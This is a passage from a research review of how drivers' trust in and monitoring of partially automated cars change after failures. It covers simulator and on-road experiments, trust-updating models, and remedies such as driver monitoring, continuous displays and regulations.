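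| Average number of times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of gaze on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

In the risky conditions, drivers trusted the car less, took over more often and watched the road more, which is a sensible response. But the experiment can't show whether the slight swerve, the rain or the money mattered. The swerve is evidence about the car, while rain and money mainly change how hard the drive is and how much a mistake matters. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first, though Ebinger and colleagues reply that this order would have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use.

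The third drive had no added risk, but the car failed twice. Each time it swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half of the participants the failures came roughly two and four minutes into the drive, and for the other half at ten and twelve minutes.

In the early group, trust fell immediately after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was rising again, and it was still rising more than a minute and a half later. By the end of the drive it had fully recovered.

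Oddly, trust seems to have risen across the second swerve, although the identical first swerve had just lowered it. Ebinger and colleagues collected ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each event, so the rating before the rise must have come before the second swerve. In the Beta model and the delta rule, a failure always lowers trust. Perhaps participants had learned from the first swerve that the car would return to its lane, so the second one worried them less.

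Monitoring followed a different course. Drivers looked at the road more after the failure and then went back to the tablet about as quickly as they had looked up. By the end of the drive they watched the road no more than at the start. Ebinger and colleagues had expected monitoring to fade slowly, as distrust did. (One sentence of their conclusion has drivers reducing their monitoring after the failure. That is a slip, since their results and their abstract both report an increase.)

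The gaze data come from 19 people and cover one-minute windows, so they can't show whether drivers looked up within two seconds or thirty. Still, if the pattern is right, there were minutes when drivers reported less trust than before but watched the road about as little. A car that estimated their vigilance from their trust ratings would have overestimated it. A simple explanation is that drivers look at the road when the car swerves and not when it drives steadily, however much they trust it. The driver who died at Mountain View also seems to have stopped watching the road again after earlier failures at the same barrier.

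Trust does predict monitoring when researchers compare different people. In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) picked the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting of 90 volunteers and had them ride in a simulated automated car. The trusting group watched the road less and did more non-driving activities. This does not conflict with what Ebinger and colleagues found, because a trusting person may always watch the road less than a less trusting one, even if he looks back at his tablet before his trust has recovered.

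### Ratings between drives

Most driving studies measure trust less often. In *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems* (Mishler and Chen, 2020), participants rated their trust after each of seven drives, and the car met a critical hazard in the fourth. *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) describes the experiment in detail. The 122 participants were students who kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, like drivers at Level 2. The hazard was a construction zone in their lane, about six seconds ahead. For some the car steered around it, for others it beeped and prompted them to take over, and for the rest it drove on without reacting.

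Of the 42 people whose car warned them that it needed help, 41 avoided a crash, compared with 16 of the 42 whose car failed silently. The warning had much less effect on trust, which rose over the first three drives and fell in both groups after the fourth, with no significant difference between them. The test statistics suggest that the gap in trust between each group and the people whose car made no error was about 40% larger after a silent failure than after a warning, so there may be a real difference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

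The drivers whose car handed over control probably lost too much trust in it. A car that detects a hazard it can't handle and hands over in time is far safer than one that drives into it.

Trust rose again slowly over the last three drives but did not return to its earlier level. The instructions may be part of the reason. Mishler asked participants to rate the system across all the drives, so those who followed the instructions should have kept counting the fourth drive. The slow recovery may therefore reflect memory of the failure as much as lasting distrust.

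Two simulator experiments at Ulm University measured trust at shorter intervals. Participants played a tablet game while a Level 3 car overtook other vehicles. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the experimenters paused the simulation and gave them a trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, a request to take over lowered the 31 participants' average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, and it was back at 5.52 after the next manoeuvre. Sixteen of them then experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and was 5.74 one manoeuvre later.

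A second request near the end of the experiment had a longer effect. Among people who had not experienced the malfunction, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12, then to 5.02 after the car took over again. The experiment ended there, so it is unknown whether or when their trust would have recovered.

Other researchers have found no loss of trust after takeover requests. Several, cited by Manchon and colleagues, suggest that drivers regard a request as a normal feature of the car. The circumstances of the requests may also have differed. In Mishler's experiment, the request came with an obstacle six seconds away, which is hard to see as routine. The mixed results are a problem for a trial-based model because the modeller has to enter each request as a success or a failure, and drivers seem to treat it as one or the other depending on the circumstances.

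The second Ulm experiment suggests that surprise accounts for much of the loss of trust. Some participants learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, their trust fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among participants without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13.

### When the car's warnings are wrong

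An automated car can also display wrong information while driving correctly. Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, separated display errors from driving errors. Sixty-one drivers took a 35-minute simulated motorway trip in a highly automated car and could do what they liked during it. Light strips around the cockpit were meant to glow green when all was well and orange when the car had detected a possible problem. For about half of the drivers, the lights wrongly turned orange four times on an empty stretch and stayed green through two real events, a slow lorry and a deer crossing the road, which the car handled correctly.

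Every driver also experienced one bad manoeuvre. The lane markings vanished for 350 metres and the car zigzagged, moving up to 1.2 metres sideways. This happened either a minute after the start or near the end of the trip.

When a false alert occurred, drivers' ratings of how well they understood the car dropped by 16 to 25 points out of 100, but their trust did not drop detectably. The zigzag lowered both. Drivers also looked at the road more whenever the light turned orange on an uneventful stretch, so a false alert could change where they looked without detectably changing their trust. Together with the quick return to the tablet in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, this suggests that gaze after an odd event is a reaction to the event itself, and that trust is a slower judgement about how well the car drives.

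Drivers may have forgiven the lights because they found reasons for them. In the interviews afterwards, people often said they had understood an alert even when it had no cause, for instance because they assumed the car had noticed something they had missed. They had more trouble explaining the zigzag. Most did not know why it had happened and were surprised to learn that the car needed lane markings to find its way.

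### Driving as a series of clips

In each session of the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, students watched ten clips meant to raise or lower their trust. They then watched twenty more, each about 26 seconds long, and rated the car after each one. In a failure clip, the car might fail to detect a broken-down lorry in fog and hit it.

Trust dropped after a failure clip and rose after the next good one, and the rise was about as clear as the drop. Even after two failures in a row, one good clip raised trust significantly. A swerve in a continuous drive also lowered trust at once, but the recovery took minutes. Discrete driving trials therefore seem to reproduce the drop in trust accurately but make the recovery much too fast.

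One reason may be that each clip starts afresh. The car that hit the lorry is undamaged in the next clip, on another road in different weather, whereas a driver whose car has just swerved is still sitting in that car. The other reason is the wording of the question. Ayoub and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I trust the automation in this situation", and the situation was the clip they had just seen, so someone who distrusts the car in general can honestly agree that it handled one red light well.

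| | What people rated | Time from one rating to the next | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | The car in this situation | Under a minute | Trust rose sharply on the next good clip |
| Ebinger and colleagues | The car at the moment | About a minute or more | Trust recovered within the drive |
| Mishler | The car over all the drives so far | Five or six minutes | Trust was still below its old level after three more drives |

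Across the three experiments, trust ratings recovered more slowly when the question was broader. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so the question may not be the cause. A researcher could easily find out by asking the same drivers all three questions after the same swerve. Until then, a recovery rate fitted to one kind of rating is not a reliable estimate for another.

The students' choices followed yet another pattern. Halfway through each clip, before the outcome, they chose whether to take over. These choices depended on the first ten clips rather than on the car's accuracy, and students who had begun with ten successes let the car continue more often. Their ratings, by contrast, soon reflected its accuracy. In the unbroken drive, however, behaviour returned to normal first. The term "reliance" covers both choosing to take over in a video and glancing up from a tablet, though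 these are very different acts.

### Early and late failures

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a machine's failure lowers trust more when it comes early or late in a person's experience with the machine. Desai and colleagues found evidence for both in experiments with robots. According to Ebinger and colleagues, late failures lowered trust more in the 2012 experiment, which used a questionnaire after the run, while early failures lowered it more in the 2013 experiment, which summed trust reports collected during the run.

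The difference could come entirely from the arithmetic. Suppose someone gives ten ratings, and her trust is normally 80 out of 100, drops to 50 after a failure, and then recovers by 10 points per rating. The failure comes just before either the second rating or the last.

| Measure | Failure before the 2nd rating | Failure before the 10th rating | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last rating | 80 | 50 | The late failure |
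| Sum of all ten ratings | 740 | 770 | The early failure |
| Drop at the failure | 30 | 30 | Neither |

When a participant reacts the same way to an early failure and a late one, her last trust rating makes the late failure look worse because her trust hasn't had time to recover. The sum of her ratings makes the early failure look worse because it includes the low ratings she gives while recovering. After a late failure, the run ends before she can give those ratings.

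Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing ratings from just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early swerve and by 35% after a late one (p = 0.63). With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two drops are equal. The data are compatible with a late swerve cutting trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by up to 12 points less.

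The zigzag results suggest the same conclusion about the immediate drop in trust. Manchon and colleagues estimate that trust fell 17 points when the zigzag came early and 26 when it came late, but the late group had more trust beforehand. In both cases, a typical driver lost between a quarter and a third of the trust they had at the time.

After an early zigzag, trust rose once, six minutes later, and then stopped rising, although the car went on to deal correctly with roadworks, the lorry and the deer. Drivers who had not yet met the zigzag grew more trusting over the same events. Among people who saw accurate lights, those with the late zigzag rated the car 7.7 points higher on average across the whole trip than those with the early one. Like the sum, this average is flawed because the late group had not yet experienced a failure for most of the trip.

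The questionnaire at the end is a fairer test, since by then every driver had experienced both the zigzag and a request to take over. Among the 28 drivers who started with little trust, average trust rose from 44 to 59 in the group that had the zigzag early and from 42 to 70 in the group that had it late. This runs against the idea that a failure does most harm when it is recent, since the late group should then have ended up lower. However, each group had 14 drivers, and Manchon and colleagues did not test this comparison.

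Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, found a similar difference between how trust fell and how it recovered in a real vehicle. Passengers at Jaguar Land Rover's test facility rode alone in a driverless pod for nine trips of about four minutes each and rated their trust after each one. On one trip the pod drove at what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short of it, and lost power. This happened on the fifth trip for 25 people and on the first trip for another 25. Trust dropped by about the same amount in both groups. Among people who had already had four good trips, trust recovered at once, and two trips later it was higher than before the incident. People who had the incident on their first trip took about seven trips to return to their starting level of trust. After nine trips the two groups gave identical ratings.

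The two groups took part in separate trials, so chance differences between them may have contributed to the result. But it agrees with the French result, and together they suggest that a failure early in a person's whole experience of a system may matter a good deal, mostly by slowing the recovery of trust, while one early in a later drive may matter little. The pod passengers and the French drivers who had an early failure experienced it almost as soon as they first used the vehicle. Ebinger and colleagues' early group experienced theirs two minutes into a third drive, after half an hour in the same simulator, including a drive with four slight swerves. The experimenters had said that each drive used a different version of the system, but people probably remembered the previous two drives. Rittenberg and colleagues similarly found that people went on distrusting an aid that had started badly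 and then improved.

### How often and how badly

Two cars can fail equally often but cause very different amounts of harm. Ayoub and colleagues varied only how often the car failed, and trust fell as failures became more frequent. Severity is harder to vary on its own because a more harmful failure usually differs in other ways too, such as how long it lasts or whether a warning precedes it.

Mishler's experiment comes closest to testing the outcome bias described by Yang and colleagues, in which people lose more trust in an aid when its error leads them to a wrong answer. The same obstacle led to a crash for 26 of 42 people with the silent car and for one of 42 with the car that asked for help. Outcome bias implies that people should have lost clearly more trust in the silent car, but the extra loss was small and uncertain. Since the cars also behaved differently, a better test would compare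 the 26 people who crashed with the 16 who met the same silent failure and avoided a crash. That comparison could still mislead, because those who crashed may have trusted the car more to begin with.

Harmless faults can greatly reduce trust. The Ulm malfunction ended with the car parked safely at the roadside, yet it lowered trust more than twice as much as the first request to take over. In Ebinger and colleagues' high-risk drive, the car never left its lane, but average trust was 34% lower than in the low-risk drive. Rain and money account for an unknown part of that difference, which is about as large as the drop in trust right after a 20-second swerve into the next lane.

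None of these people was in real danger. A crash in the simulator had no consequences for the students, and Ebinger and colleagues only pretended to take payment away from their participants. The pod trials were the most realistic, because the passengers sat in a moving vehicle and did not know that it would stop. But the pod moved at about 10 km/h, the wall was a fabric sheet with 40 to 50 centimetres of space behind it, and the passengers had an emergency stop button. Proctor describes the risk as low and expects that a more severe event would change both the drop in trust and its recovery.

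The experiments also kept people in the car. Participants rode again after the failure because the session continued, and each uneventful minute gave them a reason to trust the car again. An owner can instead switch the system off, as one man Nordhoff interviewed did for a month after violent braking. While it is off, trust can't recover the way it did in the experiments. Severe failures probably make owners more likely to switch it off. If so, the drivers who would have recovered most slowly are missing from the data, and the experiments make recovery look faster than it is on the road.

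### Fitting the equations to a swerve

As the trial-based models predict, trust in continuous driving falls quickly after a failure and usually returns over a run of good driving. The models differ in how the size of the fall depends on timing, and the results of Ebinger and colleagues allow a rough comparison.

Under the delta rule, trust falls by the same percentage however late the failure comes, which agrees with falls of 31% and 35%. The learning rate would have to be about a third to produce falls of that size.

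The Beta model predicts a smaller fall in trust for the late group than for the early group. Suppose each quiet minute counts as one success worth 20, and α and β start at 200 and 50, as in the earlier examples. The early swerve came after two quiet minutes, and a failure weight of about 130 reproduces that group's 31% fall. With the same weight, a swerve after ten minutes lowers trust by only 22%. The late group's average fall was 35%, with a margin of error from 25 to 44%, so the prediction is too low. If drivers also counted the half-hour of the first two drives as 30 more successes, and the failure weight is refitted to the early group's fall, the prediction rises to about 28%. The experiment is therefore evidence against the Beta model only if people believed each drive used a new system.

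The models do worse on recovery. With a learning rate of a third, the delta rule takes trust from 0.80 down to 0.53 after a failure, and three successes bring it back above 0.80. If each quiet minute counts as a success, this describes the swerve reasonably well. But Mishler's drivers had about a quarter of an hour of good driving after the hazard and their trust did not fully recover, while the trust of the students who watched clips recovered after one 26-second clip. Counting each drive or clip as one success doesn't work either, because three whole drives did not fully restore trust, as one clip did. No single unit of experience fits all three experiments.

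The pod trials only partly support the Beta model. Because it ignores the order of outcomes, it correctly predicts that passengers who have had eight good trips and one bad one will end up with equal trust, whenever the bad one came. But it wrongly predicts that trust built on a longer record takes more trips to restore. With the earlier weights, it needs ten good trips to repair a failure on the first trip and fourteen to repair one on the fifth, while passengers needed about seven and at most two, respectively. Strickland and colleagues' two-kernel rule, with its large but brief drops in trust, can produce the quick recovery after a failure on the fifth trip. But it also predicts an equally quick recovery after a failure on the first trip, which didn't happen.

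Proctor suggests that people who have already had a few good trips treat the incident as a momentary glitch. If he is right, a model needs to include a person's judgement of whether a failure is typical of the machine or an accident, and the same failure should count for less when she already has a settled view of how the machine behaves. None of the success-and-failure equations includes such a judgement. Li and Steyvers come closest by weighting by surprise, but in their model a more surprising error changes a person's view more, whereas the pod passengers seem to have discounted a surprising failure within a trip or two.

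Monitoring needs its own equation. If it depended on trust alone, it would return to normal only when trust did, and a false alert that left trust unchanged would not make the driver look up. A better starting point would be to model monitoring as the sum of a baseline that depends on how much the driver trusts cars in general and a response that jumps when the car does something strange and fades within a minute or so. Fitting this model would require second-by-second gaze data around a failure from drivers who must supervise the car throughout. Ebinger and colleagues' participants were free to watch videos, so their data cannot show whether a Level 2 driver would look away again so soon after a fright.

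## Ways to keep reliance in line with reliability

A driver's reliance can go wrong before he first switches a system on, while he supervises it, or in the seconds after it fails. Each stage has its remedies, but a remedy that works at one stage may not help at the next. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator went back to their tablets before they fully trusted the car again, and some of Victor and colleagues' drivers watched the road and still hit the object. A remedy therefore needs separate evidence of its effects on trust, on watching the road and on the response to a failure.

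### Telling drivers about limits in advance

Many drivers don't know their car's limitations. In an NHTSA study of early adopters of adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

Giving people better information before first use is easy, but trial-based models predict that its effect wears off. Suppose an enthusiastic salesman leaves one driver with α = 200 and β = 50 (a trust of 0.80), and a manual that describes the system's limits leaves another with α = 100 and β = 150 (0.40). After 200 successes that each add 20 to α, the Beta model predicts a trust of 0.99 for the first driver and 0.96 for the second.

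*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) summarises a 2013 driving simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems. Participants read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: a correct one, an idealised one that left out possible failures, or one that included problems that would never happen. With experience, drivers who had read an incorrect description came to understand what the system really did, but their trust and acceptance remained lower. All the drivers monitored the system less after long use.

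Drivers in the simulator corrected their beliefs because they saw how the system behaved. In the on-road study that Walker and colleagues describe, new users forgot the limitations they never encountered. Advance information may therefore affect drivers' attitudes for longer than it preserves their knowledge of a particular limit, which they need when a stopped lorry appears.

Russell and colleagues' own experiment varied what drivers were told about a car separately from what the car could do. They modified an Infiniti so that its lane steering had a good and a poor version. The good version steered through most curves, while the poor one wandered between the lane markings and needed help in curves. In a video and a briefing, some of the 96 drivers were told that they would rarely need to intervene, and the others were told that they probably would. For half of the drivers, the description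 therefore didn't match the car. All of them drove for about 45 minutes on public roads, then on a test track, where they could text or watch videos if they felt comfortable.

On public roads, the odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time were 3.1 times as high among drivers who had heard the optimistic description as among those who had heard the cautious one. If 20% of the cautious group had driven that way, about 44% of the optimistic group would have. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a ninefold difference in odds. After 45 minutes, drivers' use of their hands still depended more on the description they had heard than on the version of the steering, which made no detectable difference.

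The description also affected where drivers looked, but only on the test track and only in the good car, where drivers who had heard the optimistic description looked away for 6.4 percentage points more of the time. That description was accurate, so correct information had made them watch less. Russell and colleagues recommend describing systems as accurately as possible, but accuracy does not solve the problem if drivers look away because they expect to intervene only rarely.

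The descriptions had no significant effect on trust ratings or on how quickly drivers dealt with a surprise on the seventh of twelve test-track trials. In one version, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed steering wheel to move the car over the lane marking. In the other, the car ahead swerved away to reveal a slower one. Thirteen of the 96 drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter intervened. Response time was a rough measure, though, because Russell and colleagues counted the second kind of event as over once the cruise control had matched the slower car's speed, which could happen without the driver doing anything.

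### Practice with failures

A single failure can make drivers more attentive. In the trials after the same surprise, they spent 3.2 percentage points less of the time looking away from the road, and 8 points less when they had a video to watch. The odds of their hands being off the wheel roughly halved. Their trust ratings did not change significantly.

The drivers changed their behaviour even though the experimenters had told them there would be no second planned surprise, which makes the result more convincing. But they drove for only about a quarter of an hour afterwards, without a second failure, so the experiment can't show whether the extra watching would have lasted a month or whether they would have responded faster to another failure.

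Practice with a malfunction reduced the loss of trust in the second Ulm experiment, but this is a benefit only if the trust was deserved. In Paula and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had read how to override phantom braking did no better than the other drivers. Practising the pedal movement might help more than reading about it, or than any measure that changes trust.

Drivers' practice also has to include situations the system cannot handle. In Itoh's 2012 simulator experiment, which Russell and colleagues review, some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a stopped vehicle. Itoh suggested that they had generalised from watching it slow successfully behind vehicles that were coming to a stop. A test drive that shows only successes could teach the same mistake.

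Frequent failures seem to keep people alert. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Bliss and Acton (2003) of collision warnings that were right 50, 75 or 100% of the time. Drivers whose warnings were right half the time responded to fewer of them, but they checked their mirrors more carefully before swerving and collided less often than drivers whose warnings were always right. Carmakers would not make a car worse to get this effect, but they could stage occasional harmless failures, as long as these did not teach drivers to treat all failures as harmless.

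### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

Advance information describes what a system usually does, but a display can show the system's current capability. Lee and See's temporal specificity requires this current information. In Gao and Lee's model, providing it corresponds to a lower b₁, which makes an operator's belief follow the automation's capability more closely.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a dashboard display for a system that could use only about a third of the car's braking power. A yellow shape moved down the screen as the gap to the car ahead shrank, and grew as the two cars closed on each other. Dashed lines marked the limit of the system's braking. The shape faded towards grey in heavy rain and froze when the radar lost the car ahead.

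Twenty-four drivers used the system in a simulator, some with the display and some without. On one drive, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. On another, rain repeatedly blinded the radar. In traffic, drivers with the display braked about as quickly for severe failures as for mild ones, while drivers without it took longer as the failures grew more severe. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and drivers with it had none. The statistical test treats those collisions as independent, so the evidence is weaker if one or two drivers had most of them.

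The display encouraged early takeovers but did not eliminate late ones. In the groups of takeovers typical of traffic, drivers with the display took over 16 times in situations that Seppelt and Lee class as safe, compared with 6 times for drivers without it. Late takeovers were about equally common with the display (35) and without it (31). In rain the display made no detectable difference, perhaps because drivers used cruise control so little that they met few failures.

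A single drive could include 44 failures, so these results describe how people supervise a system that often reaches its limits, not how they respond to a first failure. Reliance also showed inertia with or without the display. Drivers used cruise control less when conditions were improving than when conditions were equally bad but getting worse.

Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, compared continuous feedback with warnings that come only when the system reaches a limit. In a simulator study, the 48 drivers relied on cruise control more appropriately with continuous feedback, acted before a failure more often, and understood the system better. Of the three displays tested, one that combined sight and sound worked best. Seppelt and Lee conclude that cars should keep drivers informed instead of merely alerting them.

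Continuous feedback suits limits that the car can measure. A cruise control system can compare how hard it can brake with how quickly the gap is closing, and show the driver the margin. It cannot show the margin to a lorry it has not detected. On Seppelt and Lee's display, the shape moves off the screen when the car ahead is more than seven seconds away, so an undetected lorry would presumably look the same as a clear road, which might even reassure the driver. Continuous feedback could help with faded lane markings, heavy rain and sharp bends, if the car's estimate of its own ability were good enough.

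### Reminding drivers to look

Attention reminders can keep people watching without changing how much they trust the system. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of those drivers still crashed.

How much a reminder protects a driver depends on its threshold. If a monitor warns after 5 seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks away for just under 5 seconds and then at the road for one never triggers a warning. If he has 2 seconds to notice a failure, he misses every one that starts in the first 3 seconds of a glance away, which is half of all failures. The monitor in the Munich simulator also limited looking away to 10 seconds in any 30. Under that limit, he could take two 5-second glances away in each half-minute and would miss a fifth of failures. He would catch every failure only if the limit on each glance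 were about 2 seconds, and such a monitor would interrupt drivers constantly.

A monitor also has to recognise inattention. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) describes a test of four systems by the American Automobile Association. None was completely accurate, but the two that used cameras did better than the two that relied on steering input. In another study it introduces, drivers looked away far more often by moving their eyes than by turning their heads, so a camera that tracks only the head will miss most glances. Biondi and colleagues say the safety benefits of driver monitoring are still unproven on the road, despite an estimate that it could save thousands of lives.

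False reminders may also lower trust. In a simulator study of collision warnings by Lees and Lee (2007), which Russell and colleagues review, false alarms with no visible cause lowered drivers' trust in the warnings. Unnecessary alarms that followed something real on the road did not lower trust, and drivers complied with them more. If the same holds for attention reminders, drivers will tolerate a reminder that comes when they have glanced at a phone, but will start to ignore a system that reminds them while they are looking ahead.

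### Keeping hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel is easier than tracking their eyes, but hands are a poor sign of attention. In Russell and colleagues' test-track study, the odds that drivers had their hands off the wheel most of the time were about a third as high when they were texting or watching a video as when they had no other task. A wheel sensor would therefore have made the distracted drivers look more engaged.

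Holding the wheel might still help a driver act sooner. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* by timing each step of the drivers' response in video of the 76 drivers from Victor and colleagues' second and third experiments. The table gives the median time before the car reached the object. The comparison of hands-on rules covers only the 60 trained drivers, and the comparison of trust leaves out four drivers with middling ratings.

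| Group | Drivers | First sign of surprise | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 30 | 7.46 s | 1.31 s |
| Did not have to | 30 | 7.62 s | 1.58 s |
| High trust | 46 | 7.57 s | 1.10 s |
| Low trust | 26 | 7.34 s | 1.91 s |

Of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel, 28 were doing so before the object came into view. But the group did not steer earlier than drivers without the requirement, and if anything steered slightly later. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

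Trust made a larger difference, and it did so between noticing the problem and steering. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later, which at 70 km/h is about 16 metres. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and some of them never touched the wheel. Drivers rated their trust only after the event, but the timing still fits the idea that those with high trust saw something odd and waited for the car to deal with it, a delay that keeping a hand on the wheel does not shorten.

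Keeping hands on the wheel may shorten the response to a sudden sideways movement. Pipkorn and colleagues cite Llaneras and colleagues (2017), who required drivers to put their hands on the wheel after they ignored visual reminders. These drivers were more successful at correcting a silent drift out of the lane. When the car ran wide in Paula and colleagues' simulator, drivers took 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering. A driver already holding it could save part of that time. Hands-on rules therefore make most sense for steering failures and least sense when the car misses an object, because the delay then lies in deciding to act.

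### Automation that switches with the driver's attention

Some Level 2 cars hand control back to drivers who ignore reminders. This punishes inattention, but it also makes drivers steer when they are least ready to. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, compared this approach with the reverse, in which drivers steer and the automation takes over when they look away.

Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times on each drive. They did one drive entirely by hand. In the backup condition they steered, and the automation took over when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the forced condition the automation steered, and it switched off when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The car strayed less from the middle of the lane with the backup than with manual steering, and its largest error was smaller than in the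 forced condition. People also found the backup less work and preferred it to forced manual driving.

The result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the backup automation never failed and kept the car near the centre whenever a driver was looking away. Participants also had to look away on cue, so the experiment can't show whether the backup would lead them to look away more often. That is the obvious danger, and measuring it would require a longer trial.

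Backup steering doesn't remove critical failures either. Suppose the automation fails once in 500 hours and the driver looks away for 12 minutes of every hour. Whether he is supervising lane centring or steering with a backup, a failure will coincide with looking away about once in 2,500 hours. The backup helps when the automation fails while he is watching the road, because he is already steering and doesn't have to take over. If he looks away for 24 minutes of every hour instead, failures will coincide with looking away twice as often.

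The evidence on switching automation off when drivers are inattentive is also discouraging at Level 3. In another simulator study that Russell and colleagues review, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers performed better when the automation handed over after a fixed six minutes than when it disengaged because they had looked away from the centre of the road. The fixed schedule was probably easier to anticipate.

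### Whether supervision can be made to work

People who accept Level 2 as workable want to make drivers better supervisors. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) recommend that cars monitor drivers for signs of disengagement, give escalating reminders through more than one sense, and take further measures against drivers who keep ignoring them. Seppelt and Lee's continuous feedback fits this approach, though it aims to help drivers understand the system rather than to police them.

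The opposing position is that the design must either not depend on the driver or keep the driver actively steering. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates two ways of dividing the steering. Under traded control, either the driver or the automation steers. Under shared control, both act on the wheel at once, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can push against it.

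Pipkorn and colleagues suggest why steering might matter. Someone driving by hand constantly predicts what he will see next, such as how fast the car ahead should grow in his view, and corrects small errors by steering or braking. A supervisor may predict only what the automation will do. When an object grows quickly in his view, he tolerates it for longer because he expects his car to brake. On this account, a reminder can turn his eyes to the road without restoring the predictions that would make him act.

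This fits the crashes among drivers who were watching, but drivers can still let go of the wheel under shared control. Steering was shared in Russell and colleagues' car, since drivers could steer along with it without switching it off, and many took their hands off anyway. Shared control keeps drivers steering only if the car won't stay in its lane without them. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane keeping would lead drivers to steer more, yet drivers of Russell and colleagues' poor version, which wandered across the lane, held the wheel no more than the others.

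Owners also have reasons to resist a car that demands effort from them. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, surveyed owners online. Of the roughly 600 who answered the question, 87% said they used partial automation because it made journeys more comfortable. A similar share said they monitored the car most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the camera recordings from the Volvo trials. Drivers who believe they already monitor the car have little reason to welcome a system that requires them to do so.

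The evidence so far supports each position for a different kind of failure. Monitoring can prevent the longest glances away from the road, and feedback can prepare drivers for limits that the car can sense. No remedy tested here has reliably made drivers act in time when the car fails to detect an object. It would be safer to improve detection or not to offer the system on roads where such objects occur. A fair test would expose several hundred drivers to the same first failure, with some steering by hand, some sharing control, some using a continuous display and some under strict monitoring.

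### What the rules require

Regulators have mostly adopted monitoring. The 2017 European rules described by Pipkorn and colleagues let drivers take their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds.

UN Regulation No. 171, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted in 2024 for driver control assistance systems, requires the car to check the driver's eyes as well as his hands, escalate its warnings, and stop if he does not respond. It also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do. Judging by Russell and colleagues' evidence, this rule about prior information should affect how drivers hold the wheel from the first day, but an accurate description of a very good system may still lead them to look away.

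Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, sets no legal requirements but strongly influences manufacturers. It assesses assisted driving on both how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and it gives credit for cameras that track the driver's gaze. It also tests cars in the cut-out scenario that Victor and colleagues used, in which the car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary object. A car does well in that test by braking for the object itself, so the test rewards more capable automation rather than driver engagement.

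In the United States, federal action has concentrated on reporting. Biondi and colleagues note that since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report collisions involving Level 2 systems. If someone also records hours of use, the reports may show which designs have the highest crash rates, but the order does not require a display, a monitor or any training.

China's industry ministry proposed a stricter approach in a September 2025 draft of a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers' hands are off the wheel and when their eyes are off the road. That April, the ministry had also told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do.
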